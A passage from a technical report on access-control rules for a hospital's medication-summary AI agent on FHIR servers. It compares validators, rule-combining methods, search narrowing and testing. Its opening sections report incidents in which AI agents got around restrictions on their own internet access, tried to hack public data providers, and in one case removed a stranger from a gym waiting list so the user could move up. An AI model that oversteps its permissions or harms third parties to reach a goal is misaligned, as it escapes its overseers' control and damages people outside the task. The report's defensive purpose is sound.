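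The review also criticized the government. The government's procedures for cyber incidents were designed for malicious activity, and officials were unsure how novel this case was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The review advised agencies that hold data to replace old technology, limit how many systems are exposed to the internet, and move data into secure central environments. It also predicted more incidents of this kind.

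Following that advice would leave fewer places where agents can find an open default. It does not settle how to handle systems that must be reachable from the internet, such as a public statistics service.

### Probing at other data sites

The Medicare portal was not the only target. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), from the nonprofit lab Transluce and elsewhere, looked for traces of agents in the public records of urlquery.net, a web security service. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, they concluded that agents had used the service to get around restrictions on their own internet access, from at least March 6, 2026. They also found three attempts to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico and the website Data USA in late May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on June 20 and 21.

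The last of these dates doesn't match the Medicare timeline, in which the agent tried the Institute before it entered the portal on June 19. Time zones can't explain the difference. Either agents went back to the Institute after the Medicare breach or the researchers found a separate run.

A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), the same group reported two more attempts, against a civil rights database at the US Department of Education and against Library and Archives Canada. Both were rudimentary and failed. Agents had also probed many other US government sites, including those of the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in ways that fell short of hacking but sometimes broke the sites' usage policies. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information.

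The researchers inferred these findings from traces that the agents left on other companies' services. Cable and colleagues linked at least some of the earlier activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI told Recorded Future News that much of it overlapped with cases in its own review of misaligned model activity, which it expected to take months.

The agents were apparently looking for ordinary public data, so a hospital can't assume that an agent with a modest task will make only modest requests. But persistent agents often fail when a site's basic protections work, as the failed attempts in the United States and Canada show.

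### An agent that removed someone from a waiting list

A smaller incident is closer to the situation of a hospital's own agent, because the agent was working for a legitimate customer. On August 10, 2026, ABC News reported that an Australian man had asked his AI assistant to book gym classes (retold in Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*). He was using OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use websites, calendars and other services on a person's behalf. The assistant got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead.

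The user, whom the reports call Andrew, then asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list. The agent tried removing the person in first place, and it worked. "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already," the agent reported. When Andrew asked it to reverse the change, it could not add the other customer back.

The gym's booking system reportedly let users cancel places without checking that the places were theirs. This resembles a login that opens every record, except that it also allowed changes. The system also seems to have had stricter checks for adding people than for removing them, which let the agent do damage it could not undo.

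The evidence for the story is thin, consisting of Andrew's account and his messages with the agent. Many readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products. The reports do not identify the exact model. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said that the latest models from leading developers would usually refuse to behave this way.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, issued a notice about the report the next day. ASD (2026) treated the case as one of an agent achieving a goal through a loophole its user had not approved. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review what the agents do. It also advised companies that run online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

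Authentication alone would not have protected the customer at the head of the queue if the agent was using Andrew's own account. A hospital scheduling agent could likewise cancel one patient's appointment to make room for another if a rule let it cancel appointments without specifying whose.

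## Authorization rules: which role may do what to which records

When a server refuses by default, the hospital has to write a rule for everything its medication-summary agent needs. A rule in Fire Arrow has four main parts:

- a client role, which is the kind of party that sends the request (Patient, Practitioner, RelatedPerson or Device)
- a resource type, such as Observation
- an operation, such as read or search
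- a validator, the test that decides whether this client may have this particular record

Each rule covers one operation, so permissions can be quite specific. Fire Arrow's *Concepts* describes a scheme in which IT staff can create patient entries but not see them, while nurses can see them but not change them.

Rules can also have optional filters. Fire Arrow's *FHIR Authorization and RBAC* describes identity filters, which limit a rule to some members of a role, such as practitioners with a medical degree. If the client doesn't match the filter, the server skips the rule. A property filter removes or replaces fields in the response, such as a patient's name.

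### The agent's eight rules

Fire Arrow has no client role for AI agents. In this example, the hospital uses Fire Arrow Server, the company's self-contained FHIR server, and registers the agent as a Practitioner, then adds it to patient 123's care team. The `CareTeam` validator gives practitioners access to the data of patients whose care teams they belong to.

```yaml
fire-arrow:
  authorization:
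    default-validator: Forbidden
    rules:
      # 1-2: name, age and sex
      - {client-role: Practitioner, resource: Patient, operation: read, validator: CareTeam}
      - {client-role: Practitioner, resource: Patient, operation: search, validator: CareTeam}
      # 3-4: drugs and doses
      - {client-role: Practitioner, resource: MedicationRequest, operation: read, validator: CareTeam}
      - {client-role: Practitioner, resource: MedicationRequest, operation: search, validator: CareTeam}
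      # 5-6: drugs to avoid
      - {client-role: Practitioner, resource: AllergyIntolerance, operation: read, validator: CareTeam}
      - {client-role: Practitioner, resource: AllergyIntolerance, operation: search, validator: CareTeam}
      # 7-8: laboratory results
      - {client-role: Practitioner, resource: Observation, operation: read, validator: CareTeam}
      - {client-role: Practitioner, resource: Observation, operation: search, validator: CareTeam}
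```

These rules limit the agent only if the server has no other rules for practitioners. If another rule lets every Practitioner read clinical notes, the agent can read them too. The hospital can prevent this by tagging the agent's Practitioner entry and adding an identity filter to the clinicians' rules to exclude anyone with the tag.

### Four requests

Suppose the agent requests the patient's current drugs with `GET /MedicationRequest?patient=123&status=active`. Fire Arrow Server handles the request in six steps:

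1. It checks that the agent's token is valid.
2. It finds the Practitioner entry that the token belongs to, which gives the agent its role.
3. It collects the rules for Practitioner, MedicationRequest and search. Only rule 4 matches.
4. It checks whether rule 4 blocks any of the search parameters, which it does not.
5. It adds conditions to the search so that it covers only patients whose care team includes the agent.
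6. It runs the search and checks the result with the validator.

The agent gets patient 123's active orders. Three other requests fail at step 3, each for a different reason:

| Request | What the server looks for | Why no rule matches | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /DocumentReference?patient=123` | search on DocumentReference (clinical notes) | The type is not on the list | No results |
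| `POST /MedicationRequest` | create on MedicationRequest | The rules cover only read and search | 403 Forbidden |
| `{ Patient(id: "123") { birthDate } }`, sent through GraphQL | graphql-read on Patient | Rule 1 covers only read | Refusal |

The search for clinical notes gives the agent an empty list instead of an error, even if patient 123 has dozens of notes. In a paper on servers that several clinics share, Fire Arrow explains that the `Forbidden` default adds a condition to the search that no record can satisfy.

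An empty list is harmless for notes, which the agent doesn't need. But if an administrator forgets rule 6, which covers allergy searches, the agent would get an empty list for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy and might write "no known allergies". A 403 would have shown that something was wrong. So on this server, a missing search permission can be more dangerous than a missing read permission.

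### Why GraphQL needs its own rules

GraphQL is a query language in which the client lists the fields it wants and can follow references between records within the same query. For example, one query can request a potassium result and the patient's name. According to Fire Arrow's *FHIR GraphQL API for Digital Health Frontends*, GraphQL queries on Fire Arrow Server are read-only and all go to one address, `/fhir/$graphql`.

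The stated reason for Fire Arrow's separate rules is to keep GraphQL access explicit. An administrator can let an agent make ordinary reads without also letting it query the same records more flexibly through GraphQL. The server restricts an ordinary search by adding parameters to it, but for a GraphQL search it may run several alternative searches and merge the results. Testing ordinary search therefore doesn't show that GraphQL search is safe, or the reverse.

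The drawback is that the agent would need 16 rules instead of eight if it used both kinds of query. Forgetting to add one of a pair causes a refusal, but failing to delete one leaves access open. For example, if the hospital withdraws the agent's permission to `search` Observations but overlooks a `graphql-search` rule, the agent can still get the results. Fire Arrow's paper warns of the same mistake in hand-written access checks, where a developer fixes a leak in ordinary searches but not in GraphQL. The summary agent doesn't need GraphQL, so the simplest choice is to give it no GraphQL rules.

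### When more than one rule matches

Suppose the agent starts to misreport doses, and an administrator tries to stop it by adding a ninth rule:

```
Rule 3   Practitioner, MedicationRequest, read   CareTeam
Rule 9   Practitioner, MedicationRequest, read   Forbidden
```

The agent then requests one of patient 123's orders by its address. Rule 3 grants the request and rule 9 refuses it. The outcome depends on how the server combines them:

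| Method | How it works | If rule 3 is first | If rule 9 is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | One refusal is enough to refuse | Refused | Refused |
| Permit overrides | One permission is enough to grant | Granted | Granted |
| First match | The first rule that applies decides | Granted | Refused |
| Additive grants | The client gets everything that any rule grants | Granted | Granted |

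OASIS defines deny overrides, permit overrides and first match for XACML. Additive grants have the same result as permit overrides here because a `Forbidden` rule doesn't remove permissions that other rules grant. On an additive server, the administrator's new rule therefore has no effect, and the agent keeps reading orders. To stop it, the administrator has to delete the permissions, take the agent off the care team or cancel its credentials.

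Additive grants are more useful when a clinician can have access to patients under more than one rule. In an example from Fire Arrow's paper, Dr. Lee works at Clinic B and is also on the care team of one patient at Clinic A. One rule covers patients of the clinician's own organization, and another covers patients whose care team includes the clinician. Under additive grants, a search returns data on all of Clinic B's patients and the one at Clinic A. Under first match, Dr. Lee would lose access to one group or the other, depending on the order of the rules. If a failed validator counted as a refusal and refusals took priority, Dr. Lee would see only patients covered by both rules.

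Deny overrides is better for exceptions. HL7's *Permission allowing most use but NOT a given practitioner* uses it to block one named person without rewriting the general permission. On an additive server, every new rule either widens access or does nothing, so each permission has to include the exception as an identity filter.

The methods also handle errors differently. If a prohibition fails with an error while another rule grants access, XACML's deny-overrides returns Indeterminate, and a deny-biased enforcement point then refuses the request. Permit-overrides grants the request.

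### Which method Fire Arrow uses

Fire Arrow's pages appear to contradict each other about how authorization rules combine. *The FHIR Authorization Tax*, an essay that doesn't specify a product, says that "the first match wins", while the paper about Dr. Lee describes additive grants.

Fire Arrow's *Editions* settles most of the conflict by showing that the company sells two products with different kinds of rules. Fire Arrow Server stores records itself, and its rules are additive. Fire Arrow Core stores no records and sits in front of another FHIR server. Its rules are "exclusive", meaning an administrator should write only one rule for each combination of role and resource type.

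If an administrator writes conflicting rules on Core anyway, Core logs a warning and uses the first rule it finds. *Concepts*, which documents Core, cautions that the order of the rules is not guaranteed, so rule 9 may or may not stop the agent there. The essay's phrase is closest to this fallback and describes Server poorly.

Core's rules also apply only to requests that pass through Core, which accepts only GraphQL. Ordinary FHIR requests go directly to the server behind it and bypass Core's rules. A hospital that uses Core must either withhold that server's address and credentials from its agent or give the server its own rules.

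*Authorization Concepts* describes Server's default as applying only when no rule matches, but the paper describes Server as adding the default to every set of matching rules. This makes no difference if the default is `Forbidden`, but if it is `Allowed`, a literal reading of the paper would mean that the default grants every request, including those that a narrower rule was supposed to limit.

### A clinician who matches a redacting rule and an open one

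Matching rules can also all grant access but differ in what they let the client see. Fire Arrow's *Property Filters* gives a configuration for a clinical study. One rule lets study staff read their organization's Patient resources with names randomized and contact details and birth dates removed. Another lets any practitioner read the full resource if the patient is in their compartment, for instance because they are the patient's general practitioner. A general practitioner who also works on the study matches both rules for the same patient.

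Neither *Property Filters* nor *Editions* specifies what happens when both rules match. If Server grants the union of what all matching rules allow, the doctor should see the real name. But *Property Filters* says that when a rule with filters matches and its validator grants access, the server applies the filters. On that reading, the doctor gets a random name.

The sample configuration may not run as written. It uses the `OrganizationCompartment` validator, which *Editions* lists as not yet available on Server. Core has that validator but lacks identity filters, which the sample also needs.

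XACML leaves a similar gap. A rule can attach an obligation to a permission, such as an instruction to remove the patient's name. Under permit overrides, evaluation stops at the first permission, and rules may run in any order. OASIS therefore warns that the resulting set of obligations is "not deterministic". The ordered version of the algorithm makes the result predictable, but whether the doctor sees the name then depends on which rule comes first.

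Whether a doctor should see a patient's real name depends on the task. A doctor treating the patient needs it, because a random name could lead to treating the wrong person, but the same doctor should not see it when working on a study. A filter based on identity can't distinguish the two tasks because the doctor is the same person in both. The hospital could instead give the doctor a separate account for the study, so that each account matches only one rule. Separate accounts matter more if an agent uses the doctor's login, because a research agent using a shared account might receive real names that the study's designers meant to hide.

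### HL7's Permission resource

HL7 has been developing a standard way to write access rules in FHIR itself. In a resource called Permission, a rule can specify the purpose of a request, such as treatment or research. HL7's *Resource* gives its current definition. Each Permission contains a list of rules and a code for how to combine them. Most parts of a Fire Arrow rule have a counterpart:

| Fire Arrow | Permission |
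|---|---|
| Client role | Actor |
| Resource type | Resource type |
| Operation | Action |
| Property filter | Limit (fields to remove) |
| Validator | No general equivalent yet |

A Permission rule can refer to one particular patient's data. But HL7's draft guide to writing access policies still lists how to write a rule based on a relationship, such as "patients can see their own data", as an open issue. Without a way to write such rules, a hospital would have to write separate rules for each patient or rely on software outside the standard.

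HL7's *Permission Rule Combining* defines six codes for combining rules. Four are deny overrides, permit overrides, and an ordered version of each. The other two, "deny-unless-permit" and "permit-unless-deny", always return permit or deny, so they also set the default. There is no code for first match. Changing the code can reverse a policy's effect without changing any of its rules. HL7's sample policies use permit overrides and open with a rule that denies everyone. Under deny overrides, that rule would lock out every user.

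HL7 removed the Permission resource from the main FHIR standard between R5 and R6. It was at maturity level 0, the lowest, in R5, according to HL7's *Resource Permission*. HL7 wants R6 to be stable enough to rule out breaking changes later, so it moved immature resources into separate guides. Permission is now in HL7's *Data Access Policies*, where it has trial-use status and maturity level 1. That guide is still under development, and its editors have commented out the profiles and examples because an authoring tool can't yet handle them.

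R6 is unfinished. HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* lists R5 as the current version and says another ballot is certain. Permission can still be used after the move, since servers can handle these additional resources much like any others, as Health Samurai's *The Problem R6 Had to Solve* explains. The demonstration *MCP Guardrail Patterns for Healthcare AI* already checks an agent's attempted write against a Permission, first refusing the write and then allowing it, but it is not a production server. For now, a hospital has to write its agent's rules in the format of the product it uses.

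### Testing the rules

A rule set needs tests for requests that should succeed and for requests that should fail. Fire Arrow's paper recommends testing searches, GraphQL queries, administrative tasks and access across organizations as well as simple reads. For the summary agent, the hospital needs at least two test patients, 123 and 456, with only 123's care team including the agent. The tests might include:

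| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read and search each of the four types for patient 123 | The right records |
| Read `/Patient/456` | Refusal |
| Search Observation without naming a patient | Results for 123 only |
| Search DocumentReference for 123 | Nothing, although notes exist |
| Create a medication order for 123 | 403 Forbidden |
| Read Patient 123 through GraphQL | Refusal |
| Remove the agent from the care team, then repeat a search | Nothing |

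The second patient is essential. According to Fire Arrow's paper, developers often overlook a missing search filter because their test server has only one organization's data. The test patients also need records of the types the agent must not see. If patient 123 has no notes on the test server, a search for them will return nothing whether or not the authorization rules work.

Because matching uses only the role, resource type and operation, a script can test every combination. Of the 1,015 basic and GraphQL combinations, the 1,007 that the agent doesn't need should fail because the agent lacks permission. A server might instead reject a new medication order because the test left out a required field, and the test would then appear to pass even if the agent had permission to create orders.

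The tests should also cover other ways to query the server, such as HFQL, Fire Arrow Server's SQL-like query language, which is in beta. *Editions* describes HFQL as subject to the same authorization rules, but it doesn't appear in the list of Fire Arrow's 12 operations, so an administrator can't tell from the list which rule governs an HFQL query.

When a test gives an unexpected refusal, Server's debug mode lists likely causes, such as a rule that covers search but not read for the same type. Core has no such tool.

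Tests can also expose mistakes in policies that look correct on paper. HL7's draft guide presents one sample policy in two tables, arranged by role and by resource type. Registration staff may create Person entries according to the role table, but may only read and update them according to the other. HL7 offers the tables only as illustrations, but a real hospital could make the same mistake, and trying to create a Person entry as registration staff would show which version its server enforces.

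Finally, the hospital can check whether its tests would catch a mistake in the rules. On a copy of the server, an administrator deletes the agent's rules one at a time, and at least one test should fail each time. Replacing a `CareTeam` validator with `Allowed` should make a test involving patient 456 fail. If every test still passes after a change, the tests would miss the same mistake on the real server.

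## Validators: tying a permission to particular patients

A rule that lets practitioners search Observations needs a validator, a test of the particular record, to limit whose Observations they can search. In the summary agent's eight rules, the validator is the only part that confines the agent to patient 123.

In health software, "validation" can also mean format validation, which checks that data is well formed, for instance that a birth date is a date and that no required field is missing. Under the rules in Oracle's *FHIR APIs Change Log* (2026), a request to create a patient without an identifier may fail this check. Format validation doesn't test permission. The search for every hemoglobin result on the server is well formed, and a doctor who is allowed to order a drug can still have the order rejected because the dose is missing. An agent can correct a format error and try again,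 but rewording a request it isn't permitted to make should never get it approved.

### Six validators and one search

Fire Arrow Server has eight validators, two of which are for relatives and devices. To compare the other six, suppose a hospital with 50,000 patients tries each in rule 8, which covers searches of Observation. The agent is registered as a Practitioner and belongs only to patient 123's care team. It sends the hemoglobin search, `GET /Observation?code=718-7`, which does not specify a patient.

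| Validator in rule 8 | What the agent should get |
|---|---|
| `Allowed` | Results for all 50,000 patients |
| `Forbidden` | Nothing |
| `PatientCompartment` | An error, because the agent is not a patient |
| `PractitionerCompartment` | Only results that name the agent, for instance as the performer of the test |
| `LegitimateInterest` | Results for every patient of the organizations where the agent has a role |
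| `CareTeam` | Results for patient 123 |

`PatientCompartment` is meant for patients' own apps. Fire Arrow's *PatientCompartment* recommends it as the usual choice there, partly because it needs no extra database lookups. It would suit a summary agent running inside a patient's app under the patient's login.

`PractitionerCompartment` would produce dangerous summaries if used for a clinician's agent, even though its name suggests that use. According to Fire Arrow's *PractitionerCompartment*, a medication order belongs to a practitioner's compartment if that practitioner requested it. Suppose a cardiologist has ordered amiodarone and a family doctor has ordered warfarin for the same patient. An agent using the cardiologist's login would list the amiodarone but miss the warfarin, whose effect amiodarone strengthens.

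`LegitimateInterest` lets a practitioner with an active role at an organization access every patient whom that organization manages (Fire Arrow, *LegitimateInterest*). An optional setting extends this access to departments and clinics below it in the hierarchy. This may be sensible for a hospital's own staff, since doctors cover for each other and patients move between wards. But an agent that has to summarize one patient would also get access to 49,999 others it doesn't need. The validator is also slow, because the server has to work out the list of patients before it can restrict a search.

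`CareTeam` is the best fit, but it works only if the hospital doesn't register the agent as a Device. Fire Arrow's *Core Concepts* lists service accounts and automated systems as typical uses of the Device role, so it is the obvious role for an agent. But neither `CareTeam` nor `LegitimateInterest` accepts Device clients, and `DeviceCompartment` covers only data linked to the device itself. An agent registered as a Device would have almost nothing to summarize unless the hospital used `Allowed`.

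### Always allowing a search

The `Allowed` validator passes every request through unchanged. If rule 8 uses it, a search of Observations matches that rule, so the server never applies the `Forbidden` default. This one setting gives the agent access to every laboratory result in the hospital, even though the server still refuses almost every other combination of operation and type.

Fire Arrow's own introductory sample has this weakness. It sets the default to `Forbidden`, then uses `Allowed` to let practitioners read and search Patient resources. On a server configured this way, any practitioner, including an agent registered as one, can list every patient. The sample is meant to teach the format of the rules, but people may copy it as it is.

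Adding a stricter rule would not fix this on Fire Arrow Server, because permissions there are cumulative. Using `Allowed` on a read is somewhat less damaging than on a search, since the client must know a record's identifier to request it. This gives little protection if the identifiers are consecutive numbers or another rule lets the client search for them.

There is still a good use for `Allowed` in the agent's rules. In FHIR a medication order can give the drug as a code or point to a separate Medication resource that describes it. Medication is one of the types that HL7 calls "master files", which belong to no patient's compartment, so a validator that looks for a link to patient 123 won't find one. If the hospital's orders use pointers, the eight rules would give the agent doses without the names of the drugs. One more rule would fix it:

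```yaml
- {client-role: Practitioner, resource: Medication, operation: read, validator: Allowed}
```

A drug's description is normally the same for everyone who takes it, so opening it to all practitioners reveals nothing about a patient.

### Who counts as a member of a care team

FHIR's CareTeam resource lists the people and organizations that look after one patient. Fire Arrow's *CareTeam* describes a validator that grants access based on this list, counting only active teams and participants whose period on the team has not ended. The hospital can therefore add the agent to patient 123's team the day before the clinic visit, with an end date the day after. The server caches memberships for 60 seconds by default and clears the cache when someone edits a team. An end date passing is not an edit, so the agent may keep its access for up to a minute longer.

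Membership can also extend beyond the participants listed on a care team. If a team includes an organization, every practitioner with an active role there can reach the patient. If it includes another care team, that team's members can too, and the server follows nested teams up to five levels deep by default. Suppose an administrator gives the agent an ordinary staff role at the hospital, and the hospital is a participant on 3,000 care teams. The agent can now reach 3,001 patients, though nobody has changed its rules or patient 123's team. The simplest precaution is to give the agent no staff role and list it on teams by name.

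A rule can also require a particular role on the team. In Fire Arrow's example, primary care providers see clinical data, while care coordinators see only care plans and tasks. The role has to come from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary, so the hospital can't invent an "AI summary" role for its agent.

Under this validator, anyone who can edit a care team can grant access to the patient's data. An agent that could create CareTeam resources for any patient could add itself to a new team and then read the chart. If staff don't keep care teams up to date, the validator also denies access to people who are treating the patient and allows access to people who have stopped.

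Some relationships fit none of these validators. McIlvenna (2018), in *Security per resource*, asked how a HAPI server could give Joe access to one Observation and Jane access to another. HAPI lets a developer attach a custom test to a rule for such cases, but respondents pointed out that the developer has to write the code that queries the database for the test.

### Checking before or after the server acts

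A validator needs facts about a record that the server often doesn't have until it has fetched the record. But checking a write after it runs is risky because the new data is already stored. HAPI FHIR's authorization component therefore checks reads after they run but most writes beforehand. For a create or update, it normally bases the decision on the request's address.

The main reason for examining responses is that a search can return more than its address suggests:

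```
GET /Observation?patient=123&_include=Observation:performer
GET /Patient?_id=123&_revinclude=Observation:patient
```

A server that checked only the beginning of each search would misjudge what both return. The first search names only patient 123, but `_include` adds whoever performed each observation, and in FHIR that can be another patient. If patient 123's wife takes his blood pressure at home and the hospital has recorded her under her own patient identity, the response includes her name and contact details. The second search looks like a request for a single Patient resource, but `_revinclude` adds every resource of the stated type that points to it, so the response contains all of his laboratory results.

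The drawback is that the server does work for requests it then refuses. The wasted work is trivial when a person clicks on the wrong chart, but an agent that tries dozens of broad searches, each covering 50,000 patients, could slow the server for everyone.

The check also makes the agent less useful, because HAPI refuses the whole response. In the blood pressure example, the agent gets none of patient 123's readings because the response includes one resource about his wife.

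### Search narrowing

Both costs fall if the server narrows the search before running it:

```
Before   GET /Observation?code=718-7
After    GET /Observation?code=718-7&patient=Patient/123
```

The agent sends the upper line and the server runs the lower one. FHIR requires a result to satisfy all the parameters, so an added condition can only remove results. If the agent asks for patient 456, the server looks for results that belong to both patient 456 and the permitted patient, and normally finds none.

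Fire Arrow applies the condition in the database query, so the database never selects the other patients' rows. Firely, another maker of FHIR servers, uses a template. Its page *Enforcing access control* describes a setting called `PatientFilter`, which contains a placeholder that the server replaces with the patient named in the client's token. The same page gives "false" as the default for the setting that turns authorization on, so the filter gives no protection until an administrator changes that default.

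Adding a condition to a search can make it fail when the client has already used the same parameter. In a forum thread called *SearchNarrowingInterceptor*, a developer describes logging in as one patient and searching for another with `_id`. HAPI's narrowing component added the permitted identifier to the requested one, and the server rejected the search with "400 Bad Request" because it did not accept two values for `_id`. No data leaked, but the message describes a format error, so an agent may spend its next several calls rewriting a query it should have abandoned.

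#### A narrowed search still needs permission

Narrowing changes what a search asks for and has no bearing on whether the client may search at all. HAPI supplies narrowing and authorization as separate components, and a hospital can install either one alone. For the hemoglobin search, the four combinations should give these results:

| | No authorization check | Authorization check |
|---|---|---|
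| **No narrowing** | Every patient's results | Refusal, after the server has fetched every patient's results |
| **Narrowing** | Patient 123's results | Patient 123's results, if a rule permits them |

By default, HAPI's component narrows only searches, so the lower left cell is less safe than it looks. A read of `/Patient/456` passes through unchanged, and without an authorization check the server answers it. HAPI also treats an empty patient list as full access, which does the most harm when narrowing is the only safeguard.

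Developers have had trouble making the narrowing and authorization components work together. In the thread that McIlvenna started, Fadeley wrote in 2020 that a HAPI rule let patients see their own insurance statements only when the search named the patient. This follows from the design, since a search that names no patient returns everyone's statements. Fadeley added narrowing, but the authorization component still refused the search. Three days later, in *Unusual SearchNarrowingInterceptor behavior*, Fadeley (2020) confirmed that narrowing ran first and added the patient to the query, and suspected a bug.

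One reply suggested dropping the compartment from the rule and attaching a custom test instead. This would probably have made the search succeed, but the rule would then permit any insurance statement, and a mistake in the custom test would leave the hospital with its own version of `Allowed`.

#### What narrowing misses

Extra conditions filter only a search's main resource type. In `GET /Observation?patient=123&_include=Observation:performer`, they filter the Observations but not the performers. According to HAPI FHIR's documentation, adding parameters to the address also cannot filter the results of named FHIR operations such as `$everything`, which returns a patient's whole record.

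A hospital can also narrow an agent's searches by code, for instance to exclude a list of sensitive tests. HAPI adds this condition to the query only if the list has fewer codes than a limit, 500 by default, because longer lists make the query inefficient. If a terminology update takes the list from 480 codes to 520, HAPI stops adding the condition and the agent can find the sensitive results. To prevent this, the hospital has to turn on result-set narrowing, which removes resources from the results after the query runs. This feature also covers included resources and operations, but so far it works only for lists of codes, so the authorization check still has to keep out other patients' records.

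A single added condition can also exclude too much. HL7 defines a patient's compartment to include any message whose subject, sender or recipient is the patient. Finding all of these messages takes three ordinary searches, or one that uses `_filter`, a parameter for complex conditions. A server that only adds `subject=Patient/123` hides messages that the patient sent about someone else. The hospital might want this, but the search then covers less than the compartment HL7 defines.

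### Removing single records from a response

A third HAPI component, the consent interceptor, can filter a response instead of sending or refusing all of it. According to HAPI FHIR, it examines each resource during a search and can drop the resource or remove some of its fields. Like the other two components, it is a framework, and the hospital's developers write the actual tests. In the blood pressure example, it could let the agent receive patient 123's readings without the entry for his wife.

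The component can drop a resource while the server is compiling the results or just before the response goes out. If it drops the resource early, the client often won't know that anything is missing, but the search is slower because the server has to inspect every match and can't reuse the results of earlier searches. Dropping it late allows reuse but can leave visible gaps in the Bundle. Either way, the component withholds the total number of matches, even when the client asks for it.

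Hiding records is more suitable when the requester is a curious outsider than when it is an agent writing a medication summary. For example, the sample code in HAPI's documentation hides every laboratory result. If a server ran that code, the agent would find no kidney function tests for patient 123 and might report that nobody had tested his kidneys.

### Changes that don't name their target

The medication-summary agent never changes the record, but many agents will, including ones like those in PhysicianBench that place orders. HAPI's practice of judging writes from the address works only if the address identifies what will change. Two kinds of request break that assumption:

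```
PATCH /MedicationRequest/555
[{"op": "replace", "path": "/status", "value": "stopped"}]

PUT /MedicationRequest?identifier=RX-77
```

The patch stops a medication order without specifying the patient. The other request is a conditional update, which replaces the order that has a certain prescription number. The server has to search for that order before it can identify the record to change.

HAPI checks authorization again once the server has determined what a request will change. The storage code notifies the authorization component before making the change, which HAPI calls a "sub-operation", and the component checks the change against the ordinary write rules. To restrict patches to patient 123, the administrator writes one rule that admits all patch requests and another that limits actual writes to that patient's compartment. If a developer writes custom storage code and forgets the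 notification, only the first rule applies, and a client can patch any patient's record, for example to stop a medication.

In HAPI, a general permission to write includes conditional updates. When shekar asked about the separate rule for these updates, the HAPI developer James Agnew replied that shekar's broader rule covered the same requests. An administrator who allows an agent to "write" orders should therefore expect that the agent can also select them by search.

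HAPI can narrow the search inside a conditional request only if the developer turns this on. Narrowing can lead to duplicates, because FHIR servers that support conditional updates create a new resource when nothing matches. If order RX-77 belongs to patient 456 and the agent may change only patient 123's data, the narrowed search finds no match, and the server may try to create a second order with the same number. Patient 456's order is unchanged, but the hospital may have a duplicate to find and remove.

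An update can also move a record from one patient to another by changing its subject. Checking only the old version would let a client add data to the chart of a patient it has no permission for, and checking only the new version would let it remove data from such a chart. HAPI FHIR (2024) includes an optional component that blocks these updates.

### Batches and bulk exports

The address of a FHIR batch doesn't show which requests the batch contains, so the server has to check each entry by the rules it would apply if that entry had been sent alone. HAPI's permission for this covers batches and also transactions, whose entries succeed or fail together. It originally covered only transactions, according to HAPI FHIR's *Changelog* (2018).

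Users have reported both missing restrictions and wrongly refused requests in batches. Тимофеев (2020), in *hapi-fhir Interceptors and batch*, wrote that narrowing ignored everything inside a batch and that the authorization check ran only once. If that was right, a batch could be used to bypass narrowing. Nobody replied in the archived thread. Kumar (2025), in *RuleBuilder for Get requests nested inside the Bundle batch operation*, reported that on version 7.4.3 a search that worked when sent directly failed inside a batch, with the message that no rule applied. Agnew asked whether version 8.0.0 behaved the same way, but Kumar had not yet tried it. Both reports are unconfirmed and concern old versions, so they are a reason to test batches but don't show how HAPI behaves today.

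Kumar's example also shows how an agent could misread the result of a batch. The server returned "200 OK" for the whole batch and put the "403 Forbidden" on the failed entry inside it. Software that checks only the outer status will record the batch as a success.

Bulk export is harder to check than a batch. It copies the data of many patients into files, and the server typically replies at once with the address of a progress page and prepares the files later. That reply contains no patient data for the authorization component to inspect, so the component has to decide from the export's parameters before the export starts. HAPI's rules can limit an export to certain resource types, and for exports of particular patients they compare the requested identifiers with the permitted ones. An earlier version sometimes permitted too much here, according to HAPI's release notes. HAPI's developers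 also added a separate step, before the permission check, for software that needs to alter an export's parameters. An alteration after the check could expand an approved export from ten patients to ten thousand.

The summary agent needs neither batches nor exports, and it has no rule for either.

### Where the standard compartment is wrong for access control

Several of these checks rely on the patient compartment, so they inherit its mistakes. In FHIR R4, 66 of the 145 resource types can belong to a patient's compartment, according to HL7's *Compartmentdefinition-patient.xml*. The other 79 never do. Some of the choices suit a search better than a permission, and a few change in the draft of the sixth release, HL7's *Base FHIR compartment definition for Patient* (2026):

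| Record | R4 | R6 draft | Consequence for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Group with the patient as a member | In | In | It can identify other patients |
| A Device, such as the patient's pacemaker | Out | Out | The patient's own implant is missing |
| A Task about the patient | Out | In | An upgrade may open it |
| Records under a linked duplicate registration | In | Out | An allergy may disappear |

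A Group resource can list its members. If patient 123 is in a group for an HIV clinic, a rule that lets a client read everything in that patient's compartment also lets it read the group and identify other people who attend the clinic. HAPI's documentation shows how to exclude groups from the compartment when writing a rule. The summary agent avoids the problem because its rules cover only four resource types, which don't include Group.

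Devices are the opposite case. HAPI's documentation has a sample rule that adds them, but HAPI FHIR's *Changelog* (2024) partly supersedes it. Since version 7.6.1, released in December 2024, HAPI has included a Device in a patient's compartment if its `patient` field refers to that patient, for versions of FHIR before R5. The change is sensible, because an agent preparing a patient for an MRI scan ought to know about a pacemaker. But it also widened existing permissions. After the upgrade, any HAPI server with a rule for all resources in a compartment began to release Devices, even though nobody had edited the rule.

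Duplicate registrations matter more to a medication summary. Hospitals sometimes register one person twice and later link the two entries. Suppose patient 123 is also patient 789, and a nurse recorded his penicillin allergy under 789. HL7's R4 definition places a linked patient's records in the compartment of the patient that the link points to. The R6 draft leaves them out and requires a separate search under the other identifier. Under the R6 draft, an agent restricted to patient 123 would miss the allergy, and the server would refuse its search under 789. Merging the two entries avoids this, because HL7 expects the merge to move the records to the surviving patient.

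One record can also belong to two people. In HL7's example of an organ transplant, a report about the recipient may point to a test on the donor. The standard doesn't specify who may see what, and it allows servers to reject such records, put them in both compartments or put them in neither. Mandel (2021), in *Patient scopes, authz logic*, reminded developers to take care when following links through resources that belong to more than one compartment. HAPI's developers made, and have since fixed, a related mistake in the code that assigns records to patients' database partitions. If a questionnaire had a patient as its subject and an organization as its author, the code could use the organization, because "author" comes before "subject" in the alphabet.

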